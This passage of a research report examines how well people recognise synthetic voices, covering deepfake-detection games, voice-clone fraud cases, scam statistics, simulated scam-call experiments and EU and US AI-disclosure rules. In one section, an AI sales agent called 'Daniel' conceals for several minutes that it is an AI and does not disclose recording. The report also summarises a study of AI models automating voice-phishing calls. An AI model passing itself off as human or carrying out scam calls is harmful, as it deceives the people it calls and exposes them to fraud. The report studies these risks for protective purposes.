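| d′ | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| c | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The last two rows are calculated from the percentages above them. A correctly recognised fake counts as a hit, so a negative c means a bias towards answering "fake".

### More sceptical, or less able to hear the difference?

Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical of all recordings but no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. The nearly unchanged score for fakes is not enough to confirm this, because suspicion alone raises that score and can hide a loss of sensitivity to those flaws.

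Players wrongly rejected 27.3% of the genuine recordings in 2021 and 35.9% in 2026. If they had only become more suspicious, with d′ still at 1.21, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes in 2026, but they caught 71%.

So both sensitivity and leaning changed. With a d′ of 0.92 and no leaning either way, players would have got about 68% right on both fakes and genuine recordings. Roughly 5 of the 8.6 points lost on genuine recordings therefore come from lower sensitivity, and the other 3.6 from a leaning towards "fake". For fakes, the two changes had opposite effects on accuracy and nearly cancelled out.

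The value of d′ depends on the recordings as much as on the listeners, so a lower d′ doesn't mean that people's hearing or judgement got worse. The 2026 game included much better fakes, and the results by type of generator show how much this affected d′.

| Source of the fakes in 2026 | Recognised as fake | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial services, such as ElevenLabs and Resemble AI | 61.3% | 0.65 |
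| Language-model systems, such as VALL-E and Bark | 65.9% | 0.77 |
| Older sequence-to-sequence systems, such as Tacotron 2 | 75.4% | 1.05 |
| Flow-matching systems, such as F5-TTS | 76.8% | 1.09 |
| Fakes from the ASVspoof 5 detection contest | 85.9% | 1.44 |

The d′ values use the same false-alarm rate, 35.9%, for every type. Language-model systems predict each fragment of encoded sound from the ones before it, much as a chatbot predicts words. Flow-matching systems reshape random noise into speech.

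The commercial services are the easiest for a fraudster to use, and players scored 61.3% on them, almost the same as the 60.8% that the Berkeley listeners scored on ElevenLabs clones. But the players' score rests on fairly little data. The combined score that Müller and Choong give for commercial and language-model systems implies that only about 1,000 of the 35,532 judgements were of commercial ones.

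The closest comparison of old fakes across the two games favours the 2026 players. In 2021, players were correct about 50–60% of the time on the hardest generators, which were built on Tacotron 2 and WaveNet. Extra suspicion alone would have raised that to between 60% and 69% by 2026, but players then recognised 75.4% of the fakes from the family that includes Tacotron 2. This is weak evidence of improvement, because two versions of the same system can differ a lot in quality, but it makes it harder to argue that the public has lost an ability it had in 2021.

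### What players learned during the game

Scores also rose less with practice in 2026 than in 2021. In 2021, people who played at least 20 rounds scored 67% in their first ten and about 80% after that, with no further gains. In 2026, players scored 67.0% in their first five rounds and 71.0% after more than 15, and they too stopped improving after about 20.

New players started at about the same level in both years, and the gap opened as they practised. If years of talking to humanlike assistants had made people worse at this, the later players should have done worse in the opening rounds, before they had practised. The comparison is rough because the 2021 figure covers only people who stayed for 20 rounds, who may have been keener or better than most.

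The small gain from practice in 2026 probably has to do with the larger number of generators. A player in 2021 repeatedly heard the same 13, all from one collection, and could learn their flaws. Someone who played 20 rounds in 2026 could hear only a small fraction of the 138.

Practice also inflates the difference between the two overall scores. Müller and colleagues counted only people who had played at least ten rounds, while the later study required only five. The average player judged about 32 clips in 2021 and 20 in 2026, so a larger share of the 2021 answers came from people who had already practised.

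### Other differences between the two games

The score for genuine recordings changed the most, but the recordings themselves also changed. In 2021 they all came from ASVspoof 2019, the same collection as the fakes. The data page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, lists three sources for 2026: ASVspoof 5; LJSpeech, in which one woman reads aloud; and In-the-Wild, which its own Hugging Face page describes as recordings of 58 celebrities and politicians from online videos. A politician's speech recorded on a bad microphone and compressed by a video site could easily sound artificial to someone listening for fakes. The released data give the source of each clip, so other researchers could check whether most of the genuine clips mistaken for fakes came from one of the three sources.

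Better fakes may also have made the genuine recordings seem less real, as clones did when Lavan and colleagues mixed them with the same human voices. That would lower the score for genuine speech even if the public had not changed.

Müller and Choong write that each clip had a 50% chance of being genuine, but their results also don't match this. With an even split, overall accuracy should be halfway between the scores for fakes and for genuine recordings, at 67.7%. They report 68.7%, which fits only if about 65% of the judged clips were fake. Their separate scores for newer and older generators give the same estimate, and 75 of the first 100 judgements displayed on the Hugging Face page are of fakes.

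This matters because players learned the right answer after every clip, so they could notice that most were fake and adjust. For a listener who wants as many right answers as possible, the best criterion is:

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

Here p is the share of fakes. With p at 0.65 and d′ at 0.92, the best c is about −0.67, a much stronger leaning towards "fake" than the players' −0.10. A little learning during the game could therefore explain the whole change in leaning, but not if fakes were just as common in 2021. Müller and colleagues also describe an even split for that year. The scores can't confirm that split because they were almost equal for fakes and genuine clips.

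The data could help show whether new players in 2026 brought their suspicion from ordinary life or picked it up from the game. If they already leaned towards "fake" on their first clip, they brought it with them, whereas a leaning that appeared only after ten or fifteen rounds came from the game.

The choice of fakes also complicates the comparison. Both games more often played fakes from generators that were better at fooling people. Under the researchers' formula, a generator that players caught 55% of the time came up about eight times as often as one they caught 97% of the time. This kept the game interesting, but it also made the score for fakes depend on which generators were included and how often each came up, which shifted with the players' own performance.

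The players were volunteers who had found a website about audio deepfakes. In 2021, 57% rated their IT knowledge at 4 or 5 out of 5, and 78% were not native English speakers. The 2026 participants were mostly young, and some may have played both times. The two groups also differed in ways that are hard to explain. In 2021, older players did worse and native speakers did slightly better, but neither pattern reappeared in 2026, when the age analysis covered people aged 18 to 49.

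Müller and colleagues guessed in 2021 that younger people did better because they had more exposure to digital content, although hearing loss was another possibility. Neither game included a question about how often players used a voice assistant, so the results can't be used to test that guess or to link any change to assistants.

Müller works for both Fraunhofer and Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices, including some of those in the 2026 game. The findings do not reflect well on that business, and they are easy to check because the data are public.

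If the public as a whole had begun to lean towards answering "fake", other recent tests should show it too. San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues tested 54 native speakers of Spanish or Japanese in *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (2025) and found an overall accuracy of 59%. Müller and Choong themselves note that these listeners tended to answer "real". The shift towards scepticism may exist, but so far the evidence for it comes from one game.

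### People mistaken for machines

Reports from call centres suggest that some scepticism exists outside the laboratory. On 27 June 2025 Bloomberg published "Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI", about staff at the outsourcing company Concentrix. Landymore summarises it in *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI*. Jessica Lindsey, who took calls for American Express, told Bloomberg that customers regularly shouted at her to put them through to a human or asked whether she was an AI. She sometimes coughed or giggled to prove that she was real, or asked callers what they would like her to say. Often they just yelled and hung up. Her colleague Seth Sullivan estimated that callers asked him whether he was an AI once a week, and one customer quizzed him about his hobbies for 20 minutes.

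In signal detection terms, these are false alarms. A customer who hangs up on a real employee has to start again, and the employee is mistaken for a fake despite doing nothing wrong. Lindsey's coughs may have failed to convince callers because they no longer see a cough as evidence that a speaker is human. If so, they are right, since companies now sell voices that sigh and laugh on cue.

But the callers had other reasons to suspect a machine. Many had just dealt with an automated menu or an AI agent before they reached Lindsey. Sullivan also blamed the script, which staff had to follow exactly or risk losing their jobs. A union official quoted by Landymore said scripts and electronic monitoring had been making call-centre staff sound robotic since the 1990s. Callers who think a person reading a script is a machine may be judging the words more than the voice.

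Concentrix put both workers on leave the day the article appeared and dismissed them soon afterwards, according to *The Price Workers Pay for Speaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the Communications Workers of America. The union filed charges with the federal labour board, alleging illegal retaliation. It represents workers in the industry and wants limits on AI there, so it has an interest in publicising such stories. No one appears to have measured how often customers make this mistake, or whether they make it more often than five years ago.

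People also mistake AI voices for human ones. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a call that an ABC Radio host in Brisbane received from "Daniel" about selling property. By her account, it took her several minutes to realise that Daniel was an AI agent. The agent did not say so at first, and it did not tell her the call was being recorded.

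Jean Burgess, a professor at the centre, thinks the agent probably ran on an ordinary language model with instructions to stay in its role and steer the conversation back to sales. Such an agent may not answer clearly when asked whether it is a machine. The centre warns that calls like this could make people distrust genuine callers or avoid the phone altogether. It also expects people with unusual speech to suffer more than others, because listeners may mistake them for machines.

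Daniel, an AI caller, phoned uninvited on behalf of a real business and passed for human for several minutes. If humanlike voices do weaken people's guard against strangers on the phone, calls like this are a more likely cause than voice assistants at home. However, the host eventually realised that Daniel was an AI and presumably became warier.

### Two frauds

Arshad describes a fraud against Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California. One morning in May, a man called from an unknown number and said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. Del Mastro then heard a voice she took to be her daughter's, panicking and apologising, before the man cut it off. He asked whether anyone was with her and ordered her not to speak. Over five hours she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. When her daughter wasn't at the shop where the man had promised to release her,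 Del Mastro called her and learned she had been at work all day.

The voice spoke only briefly, so Del Mastro had little time to listen for flaws. A man giving orders did the rest of the talking. The caller deliberately kept her on the line, which stopped her from ringing anyone else. The main evidence of cloning is that she recognised the voice, but a terrified parent might mistake another woman's sobs for her child's. The phone call that ended the fraud would have worked just as well at the start, whether or not the voice was cloned.

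In the other, much larger case, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 2024 after a video call with fakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The worker had at first suspected phishing, but dropped the suspicion because the people on the call looked and sounded right. He could have checked by calling the finance chief on a known number.

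Neither case shows any sign that the victim had grown used to an AI assistant, and both victims were mistaken about who was speaking.

### What surveys measure

Individual cases can't show how common such frauds are. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), produced with the Stop Scams Alliance, has the best sample of the recent American surveys. Gallup questioned 5,173 adults from a randomly recruited panel in January and February 2026. Six per cent had been scammed in 2025, and another 4% lived with someone who had. Gallup estimates that about 15 million adults lost roughly $68 billion.

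According to Arshad, 12% of the scams people reported in the survey involved AI or a deepfake. Given the number of victims, that is probably about 40 to 60 cases, and the category is not limited to cloned voices. Arshad notes that the true share may be higher, because victims don't always realise that a scammer used AI. It could also be lower, because victims judge for themselves whether a voice was artificial, and people are bad at this. People who have become more suspicious of AI will also report more AI scams, even if criminals change nothing.

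The survey had nearly a dozen sponsors, including consumer groups, technology platforms, telecom firms, financial companies and the FINRA Foundation, which is linked to the regulator of American stockbrokers (FINRA Foundation, 2026). Several of those industries are arguing over who should pay for fraud. Their interests are a reason to read the conclusions carefully, but they don't undermine the sample.

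Other surveys give different rates, mostly because they measure different things. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026) surveyed 3,110 adults, of whom 9% had lost money or data in the past year. In a poll reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 17% of adults had at some point been scammed out of money.

People are generally confident that they can spot scams, but less so when the scam uses an AI-generated voice. In GASA's survey, 86% felt confident of recognising a scam, and 43% of all participants had interacted with a scammer. This doesn't prove overconfidence, since a person can answer a scammer's call and then hang up. InvestmentNews' *Americans see fraud everywhere* covers a survey by the CFP Board, which certifies financial planners, in which 71% said they could spot traditional phone and email scams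 but fewer were confident about AI-generated voices. This is consistent with people learning that machines can copy voices, though they may well have learned it from the news.

Companies that sell scam protection also publish surveys, usually with more dramatic language. *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (Lindberg, 2026) presents a survey of 1,614 American adults for Truecaller, which makes a caller-identification app and benefits when people are afraid to answer unknown numbers. Lindberg concludes that AI scams are pushing the country into "communication paralysis".

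### Why rising complaints cannot identify the cause

The newest official figures are mostly unrelated to cloned voices. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), Americans filed 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. About 2% of the complaints (22,364) mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of that, and the AI in those cases may have been a chatbot writing messages or a fake video of a celebrity. Distress scams, in which the caller poses as a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice, cost victims just over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI total.

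These figures can't yet show a trend, because in 2023 and 2024 the FBI did not record whether complaints involved AI. Even its older categories can be hard to compare over time. Among people aged 60 and over, complaints about phishing and spoofing rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024. Changes in how people file complaints or how the FBI sorts them probably explain part of this eightfold rise.

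The FTC has a longer series on imposter scams. *The Rising Scam Economy* (FTC, 2026), its testimony to a congressional committee in March, counts more than a million reports of these scams in 2025, with losses of over $3.5 billion. Losses have nearly tripled since 2020, according to a later FTC announcement (2026). Synthetic voices became convincing over the same period, but the timing alone doesn't establish that they contributed to the increase.

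However, many imposter scams do not involve voices. Reports of government impersonation rose 40% in 2025, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls (FTC, 2026). Across all kinds of fraud, scammers most often made contact by text message.

The share of people reporting fraud to the FTC who had lost money rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, while the number of reports stayed about the same. The share may have risen because people became easier to fool, either because scams were more persuasive or because people were less careful, but it would also rise if people who spotted a scam in time stopped reporting it. The FTC also cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints.

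The number of complaints equals the number of impersonation attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the share of victims who report it. In this invented example, complaints double in four different ways.

| Invented situation | Attempts | Succeed | Victims who report | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 1% | 5% | 50 |
| Cloning gets cheaper | 200,000 | 1% | 5% | 100 |
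| Clones get better | 100,000 | 2% | 5% | 100 |
| Assistants make listeners less wary | 100,000 | 2% | 5% | 100 |
| Publicity encourages reporting | 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 100 |

Better records of attempts and unreported fraud would distinguish some of these rows, but they couldn't show whether clones had improved or listeners had become less wary, because either change would raise the success rate in the same way. Cloning became cheaper and better over the same years that assistants became humanlike. Complaints could fall while assistants were doing harm if banks blocked more payments or phone companies blocked more calls.

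To separate the causes, researchers would need places where humanlike assistants arrived at different times but criminals had equally good cloning tools throughout. A company might release its assistant in one language a year before another, but scammers may also target the more widely spoken language first. A bank could make a cleaner comparison by moving randomly chosen customers to a humanlike phone agent before the rest. Criminals would not know who was in which group, and both groups would face the same scams. The bank could then compare how much money each group lost to impostors, including cases that customers reported to the bank but never to the FBI or FTC.

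## Simulated scam calls and unwarned listeners

Comparing customers' losses in this way would show a bank how many people impostors had persuaded, but not whether those people had noticed anything odd about the voice. Researchers have studied this by inserting a synthetic voice into an ordinary conversation, by asking people how they would respond to a recorded scam, and by phoning people who were not expecting a call. Whether people notice a synthetic voice depends heavily on whether anyone has suggested it might be synthetic, and noticing it is only loosely related to refusing the caller's request.

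### When nobody mentions fakes

Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition*, told 31 people in the Czech Republic that the study was about the usability of voice messages. A narrator sent each participant five voice messages over WhatsApp for a game of Two Truths One Lie. Each message contained three statements about a country, and the participant replied with a voice message saying which one was false. One of the five messages was a deepfake of the narrator's voice. The introduction to the game asked participants to report anything out of the ordinary.

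Nobody did. One man asked to hear the synthetic message again, then answered the question like everyone else. Afterwards, the researchers used a questionnaire to ask whether anything about the recordings had seemed unusual, still without mentioning deepfakes. Thirteen people said that the synthetic message had poorer sound quality, but only one (3.2%) described a sign of a deepfake. When the researchers then revealed that at least one message was fake and asked participants to find it, 26 of the 31 (84%) picked only the synthetic message. Picking one message at random would succeed 20% of the time.

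The participants' hearing was the same during the game and the questionnaire. A third of them said they were concentrating on the facts about each country and so did not consider that a voice might be fake. The 13 who noticed the poor sound had an innocent explanation, since voice messages often sound bad. Something similar may have happened to Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners, who rated synthetic voices differently from real ones but failed to mark them as synthetic.

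The Czech study used a mediocre fake. Twelve specialists rated its quality 3 out of 5 on average, and most participants who found it said it sounded different from the other messages. A better fake would probably have lowered the 84%, but the 3.2% had little room to fall. The sample was small and unusual, with an average age of 22 and many participants from IT. Only one of 31 succeeded, so the true rate for such people could be as high as about 17%. The messages were also harmless, and a request for money might have aroused more suspicion than a fact about India.

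Knowing about deepfakes did not make these people think of them. Twenty-six of the 31 had heard of deepfakes before, and six of those took an active interest in them. In Malinka and colleagues' second experiment, 85 other people heard pairs of recordings and picked the fake in each. Those who had heard of deepfakes were right 92% of the time, against 67% for those who had not. Only 16 people had not heard of deepfakes, and they may have differed in other ways, such as technical background. Still, the two experiments together fit Levine's truth-default theory well, in that knowing about fakes helps people who are asked to look for one but rarely makes people suspect one unprompted.

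The participants' average confidence that they could detect a voice deepfake rose from 2.3 to 2.9 out of 5, presumably because most had just spotted one when asked to.

A more alarming introduction may do little to improve accuracy once people are already listening for fakes. Erscoi and Kinnunen told some participants that a hostile actor was targeting users of a social media platform, and told others that they were evaluating a groundbreaking technology. They asked everyone to mark speech that sounded artificial. The choice of introduction had no overall effect on accuracy, though with 47 participants the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest one.

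### AI and human voices in recorded scams

In a much larger study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,100 American adults and interviewed 12 people. Each survey participant heard one recording or read one transcript, chosen at random from 37 versions. The scams involved a MasterCard account, a Gmail account, a charitable donation, a story about the police and a grandmother, and a sister in distress. Participants rated how persuasive, trustworthy and human the caller seemed, among other qualities, and said whether they would comply.

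The researchers compared AI voices from six suppliers with human recordings. In conversations without a scam, Sesame's was the only generic voice that matched a human voice on ratings of human-likeness. It scored significantly higher than the voices from Meta, OpenAI and Google, but not significantly higher than those from Play.AI and ElevenLabs. A clone made with ElevenLabs also matched the human recording. Four of the eight researchers work at Meta, which has an interest in how its voice compares with competitors', but the result does not favor Meta's voice.

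When the callers moved from neutral conversation to a scam, their ratings fell on every scale, including human-likeness. This happened with transcripts as well as recordings, so the words were at least partly responsible. A suspicious request may itself lead a listener to decide that the caller is a machine. A listening test with neutral sentences doesn't capture this effect.

Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure. The rate was 36.1% for the call from the sister in distress, which used a cloned voice. The odds of complying with that call were 5.33 times those for the MasterCard call, which implies a rate of about 10% for MasterCard. The rate for the Gmail call was similar to MasterCard's. The difference between the sister's call and the MasterCard call does not isolate the effect of cloning, because the two calls differed in both voice and story.

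Participants also had to imagine the relationship. They heard a ready-made recording of someone playing a sister, not their own sister's voice, so the survey did not test whether they could tell if a caller was really her. People may misjudge what they would do in a real emergency, and counting "unsure" as compliance raises the figures. The 36.1% is better evidence of which stories people find hard to refuse than of how many would lose money.

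The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive participants found the caller, regardless of whether they thought the voice was human or AI. This is not strong evidence that voice quality hardly matters, because the answers about persuasiveness and compliance measure nearly the same thing. Somebody who has decided to comply will naturally call the caller persuasive. All the ratings also rose and fell together, so a more humanlike voice could increase compliance by making the caller more persuasive.

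In the interviews, several people said that hearing an AI voice made them more suspicious than reading the same words. This is some evidence of the wariness that the habituation argument depends on. Lavan and colleagues did not find that wariness in their trust ratings, which they collected using a sentence about rainbows. People may not become suspicious of a synthetic voice until it asks them for something.

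Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger of present systems is cheap automation, not superhuman persuasion. They estimate that phone fraud loses money if criminals pay human callers American wages, while several AI systems could make it slightly profitable. Real scam call centres often pay much less, so automation may save them less than this comparison suggests. But if automation increases the number of calls, fraud could grow without any change in how the public judges voices.

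### Do people who use voice assistants do better?

The survey also includes one of the few direct measures of experience with voice assistants. Heiding and colleagues found no association between detection and use of either voice assistants or AI in general. Participants who never used voice assistants identified AI callers 53.9% of the time, compared with 46.1% for frequent users. For AI in general, the figures were 54.4% for people who never used it and 51.2% for those who used it often or very often. Herrmann and Cui, who tested the older voices of Alexa and Siri, had also found no link between experience with assistants and sensitivity.

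These results count against the idea that everyday use makes people better at spotting impersonation, but they do less to rule out harm. The raw gap of nearly eight points between frequent users and non-users of voice assistants is in the direction that critics of humanlike assistants would expect. By the same formula as for the missing experiment, researchers would need about 640 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. The survey of 4,100 people may not have included that many in both groups.

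Without each group's score on human voices, the percentages also can't separate lower sensitivity (d′) from a greater readiness to answer "human".

Participants identified 70.3% of the AI voices they heard, more than the 61% that Barrington and colleagues found in an announced test, but they recognised human voices as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the recording. If all the other responses to human voices were "AI", d′ was between about −0.2 and 0.4, with a strong bias towards answering "AI" (c between −0.6 and −0.3). The scores for users and non-users are well below 70.3%, so they probably include other material, such as the transcripts, on which people scored 53%.

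As in Herrmann and Cui's study, frequent users may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to assistants. The comparison covers only detection, and using an assistant could make people more willing to do what an artificial voice asks without changing their ability to detect one.

### The imperfection heuristic

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 Americans 16 short recordings of the openings of scam calls. Participants knew that some voices were AI. They labeled each voice "AI", "human" or "unsure" and explained their decisions. Two men and two generic AI voices delivered the same four scripts, each once calmly and once urgently.

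Participants most often answered "human" for six of the eight AI recordings and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. Their sensitivity to the difference was close to zero. They answered correctly only 37.5% of the time, which the researchers describe as worse than chance, but this score counted "unsure" as a mistake. The results for each clip imply that between 12% and 20% of answers were "unsure" and that roughly 42% to 47% of the remaining answers were correct, which is much closer to guessing.

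Many participants treated pauses, breaths, stumbles and words such as "um" as proof of a living speaker. Bhatti and colleagues call this the *imperfection heuristic*, the belief that people make mistakes when thinking aloud while machines speak flawlessly. Participants also called some human speakers artificial because they sounded too smooth, clear or monotonous. Jessica Lindsey, the call-centre worker who coughed to prove she was real, was appealing to the same belief.

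The heuristic could not have helped in this experiment, because the researchers wrote the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice. The results therefore show that people rely on imperfections, but not how well the heuristic works on ordinary calls. The human speakers were also paid to read a script, and people reading aloud can sound stiff. With only two men and two AI voices, one odd speaker could have changed the results a lot. But companies now sell AI voices that hesitate and laugh, so it would be unwise to count on the heuristic outside the laboratory.

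Humanlike assistants could weaken the heuristic by letting people hear a machine say "um". One participant already suspected that someone could add breathing and background noise to an AI voice to trick people. Security training seems to have made little difference. The nine people who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes got an average of 9.6 recordings wrong, counting "unsure" as wrong, compared with about 10.3 for the others.

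One participant gave a different kind of explanation, writing that the voice was "definitely AI generated by that particular bank for customer services". The recording was a simulated scam, and the listener took the supposedly artificial voice as a sign that it came from the bank. Someone who reasons this way on a real call could correctly recognise a synthetic voice and feel reassured by it. People who worry about habituation fear this outcome, but the remark fits the argument from lost cue validity better because it depends on a belief about how banks operate.

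This is a single remark in a study of 22 people. The researchers asked who or what was speaking, not whether the call was honest, and the participant might well have refused to give the caller any details. There is also no evidence that this person's expectations of banks came from using an assistant. They could have come from automated phone lines, which have been around long enough.

### Calls that people did not expect

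In 2017, before assistants sounded convincingly human, Tu, Doupé and colleagues made simulated scam calls to 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University (*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, 2019). They divided the phones into ten groups of 300 and tested a different version of the call on each. A recorded message claimed to come from either the tax authority or the university's administration and asked for part of an identity number. The researchers recorded whether people entered any digits, but not which ones, and then explained that the call was part of a study.

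One comparison changed only whether the voice was synthetic or a recorded human. In calls claiming to be from the tax authority, the researchers judged that the synthetic voice possibly tricked 2 of 300 people and the human voice possibly tricked 6. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few cases, the human voice could have been anywhere from somewhat less effective than the synthetic one to about 15 times as effective. The result therefore doesn't show whether an artificial voice helped warn people in 2017.

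The choice of organisation had a clearer effect. Calls with a synthetic voice possibly tricked 70 of 900 people (7.8%) across the three versions that claimed to come from the university, and 31 of 1,500 (2.1%) across the five that claimed to come from the tax authority. These calls also differed in other ways. Dozens of staff apparently gave information when the message seemed relevant to their pay, even though the voice was robotic and produced with 2017 software.

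Some people explained afterwards why the call had not convinced them. Sixteen of their reasons were that the tax authority or the university would not make such a call, and only one was that the voice was synthetic. This agrees with Levine's view that people catch lies mostly by comparing them with what they know. It also means this protection lasts only as long as honest organisations avoid making such calls.

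People can also resist a call without judging the voice. Sharevski, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, phoned 72 people, half of them legally blind, the day before an interview they had booked on another pretext. The calls played a scam message about an interest rate or a social security number. Some people first heard a spoken warning that the call was probably a scam, and some of those warnings explained why.

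Only two people pressed the key requested in the message. Both had heard the longer warning, and neither had fallen for the scam. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time. None of the 24 people who heard no warning pressed the key. This doesn't show that the public is well protected, because many people never spoke to or listened to the caller. Of the 36 calls about interest rates, 20 went to voicemail. People who remembered why they had ignored the call mostly mentioned the unknown number, a "Scam Likely" label from their phone company or the spoken warning. The two who mentioned a synthetic voice also mentioned the warning.

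The study can't show how much the warnings helped, because no unwarned participant fell for the scam. It does show that ignoring unknown numbers protects people from this kind of call. Humanlike assistants could make such calls more dangerous only if they made people more willing to answer unknown numbers, and there is no obvious reason they would.

A familiar number removes that protection. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a study from the German information-security research centre CISPA, tested seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a simulated scam call in that voice, apparently from a number they trusted. The researchers found the combination of cloned voice and trusted number "highly persuasive" in getting people to do what the caller asked.

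With only seven pairs, even a complete count of who complied would be weak evidence about the public. The study also did not separate the effect of the voice from that of the number, and a familiar name on the screen may have convinced people of the caller's identity before the clone spoke. But it tested how people responded to the voice of someone they knew, which the survey by Heiding and colleagues could not do. Both members of the pairs thought such a scam would work especially well in a supposed family emergency.

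Participants saw no ready defence except a codeword that relatives or friends agree on in advance. Calling back would also work if the real person answers, because faking a caller ID does not redirect return calls.

### Recognising AI, recognising a scam and refusing

These studies measured three different things: whether people recognised a synthetic voice, whether they recognised a scam, and whether they refused the request.

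| Study | Recognised a synthetic voice | Recognised a scam | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malinka and colleagues | 1 of 31 unprompted; 26 of 31 when asked | No scam took place | No harmful request |
| Heiding and colleagues | 70.3% of AI voices, but people also called most human voices AI | Trust ratings fell when the call was a scam | 83.5% said they would |
| Bhatti and colleagues | d′ about 0 | Not asked | Not asked |
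| Tu and colleagues | One person gave it as a reason for doubt | 37 people said the call had not convinced them | 2,852 of 3,000 entered no digits, many because they never answered |
| Sharevski and colleagues | Two of 36 mentioned it in the interest-rate calls | Mostly from the number, a label or the warning | 70 of 72 |
| *You Creep! It Really Worked!* | Interviews, no score | Interviews, no score | The calls were "highly persuasive" |

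People can recognise a bot, recognise a scam or refuse a request without doing the other two. Ron O'Brien, a job applicant interviewed by AARP, recognised a bot but not the scam. The person who pressed a key to waste a scammer's time recognised the scam but still did what the message asked. Among those who entered digits in Tu and colleagues' experiment, 37 later said the call had not convinced them, and a few said they had entered false numbers. Some may have said this to save face, since they had just learned that the call was a test. People who let an unknown number ring refuse the call without recognising a bot or a scam.

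Recognising an AI voice protects people only if those who recognise it are more likely to refuse the caller's request. If an AI voice claiming to be from a bank calls a large group of customers, and those who recognise it as AI comply as often as the rest, recognising it has not protected them.

| Invented situation | Recognise AI | Comply after recognising it | Comply without recognising it | Comply overall |
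|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 5% | 15% | 8% |
| Training improves recognition | 90% | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| Customers expect the bank to use AI | 70% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

In the last row, customers recognise the voice as often as before but no longer treat it as a reason to refuse. Compliance nearly doubles, yet a listening test would show no change in recognition. Better recognition would not help these customers, because their compliance rate is 15% whether or not they recognise the voice.

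To test whether humanlike assistants have this effect, researchers would need to ask the same people how often they use assistants, whether they think a caller is AI and whether they would comply. The critical question is whether, among people who recognise the voice as AI, frequent users of assistants comply more often than others. A survey should ask about compliance before mentioning AI.

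## Rules and experiments on disclosure

When an AI caller says it is an AI, the listener doesn't have to judge whether the voice is human. European law now requires this *spoken disclosure*, and American regulators have proposed requiring it. How much it protects people from impersonation depends on what they do with the information and what they assume about callers who disclose nothing.

### What European law requires

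Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that develop AI systems, or sell them under their own name, to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI by the time the interaction begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this duty, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. For larger companies, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

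The Commission expects AI phone agents to identify themselves explicitly at the start of a call, for example by saying "This is an AI-powered assistant", with reminders in longer conversations where appropriate. A distinctive tone can support the statement but can't replace it. Calling the agent an "assistant" is not enough, since an assistant could be a person. The agent must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. A Brisbane radio host took several minutes to recognise that "Daniel" was an AI agent. If Daniel phoned people in the EU, it would have to tell them this at the start of the call.

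Companies need not disclose that a system is AI if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases that leave such a person with almost no doubt. Its examples include coding tools for professional developers and AI that only operates a home appliance. The exception is more likely to apply to a robotic voice than to a human-sounding one. Knowing that AI agents exist does not count as recognising one on the phone. A company whose agent phones the general public can hardly rely on the exception, even with a robotic voice, because some of the people it calls will be old or unfamiliar with AI.

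A separate duty to disclose deepfakes falls on whoever uses the AI professionally. The European Commission's example of a voice deepfake is a podcast that discusses the news in the cloned voices of its regular presenters and a guest. A cloned voice for an audiobook character does not count if nobody is misled about who is narrating. The Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* has detailed rules for labelling deepfakes. Audio-only deepfakes cannot display an icon, so the code requires an audible disclaimer, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The code does not cover the duty to disclose an AI agent at the start of a call.

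Developers must also put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Commission's page about the code implies that this extra time also applies to deepfake labels, but the later guidelines limit it to the marks, and Freshfields reads the law the same way. Listeners can't hear the marks, so the marks would help during a call only if a phone or network checked for them.

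The European Commission also wants disclosures to be proportionate, partly to avoid habituation. A customer who hears the same sentence at the start of every delivery call will probably stop listening to it, as people did with repeated security warnings. The Commission considers one prominent notice enough for most conversations but expects reminders in riskier ones, such as those about financial advice.

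### The American proposals

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, proposed a similar rule in August 2024. The proposal, published in the Federal Register, would require anyone calling with an AI-generated voice to disclose this at the beginning of the call. The rule would cover only outgoing calls, so it would not require a bank to tell customers who call in that they have reached an AI agent. The FCC also asked whether to add a special tone. It proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use a synthetic voice to make calls.

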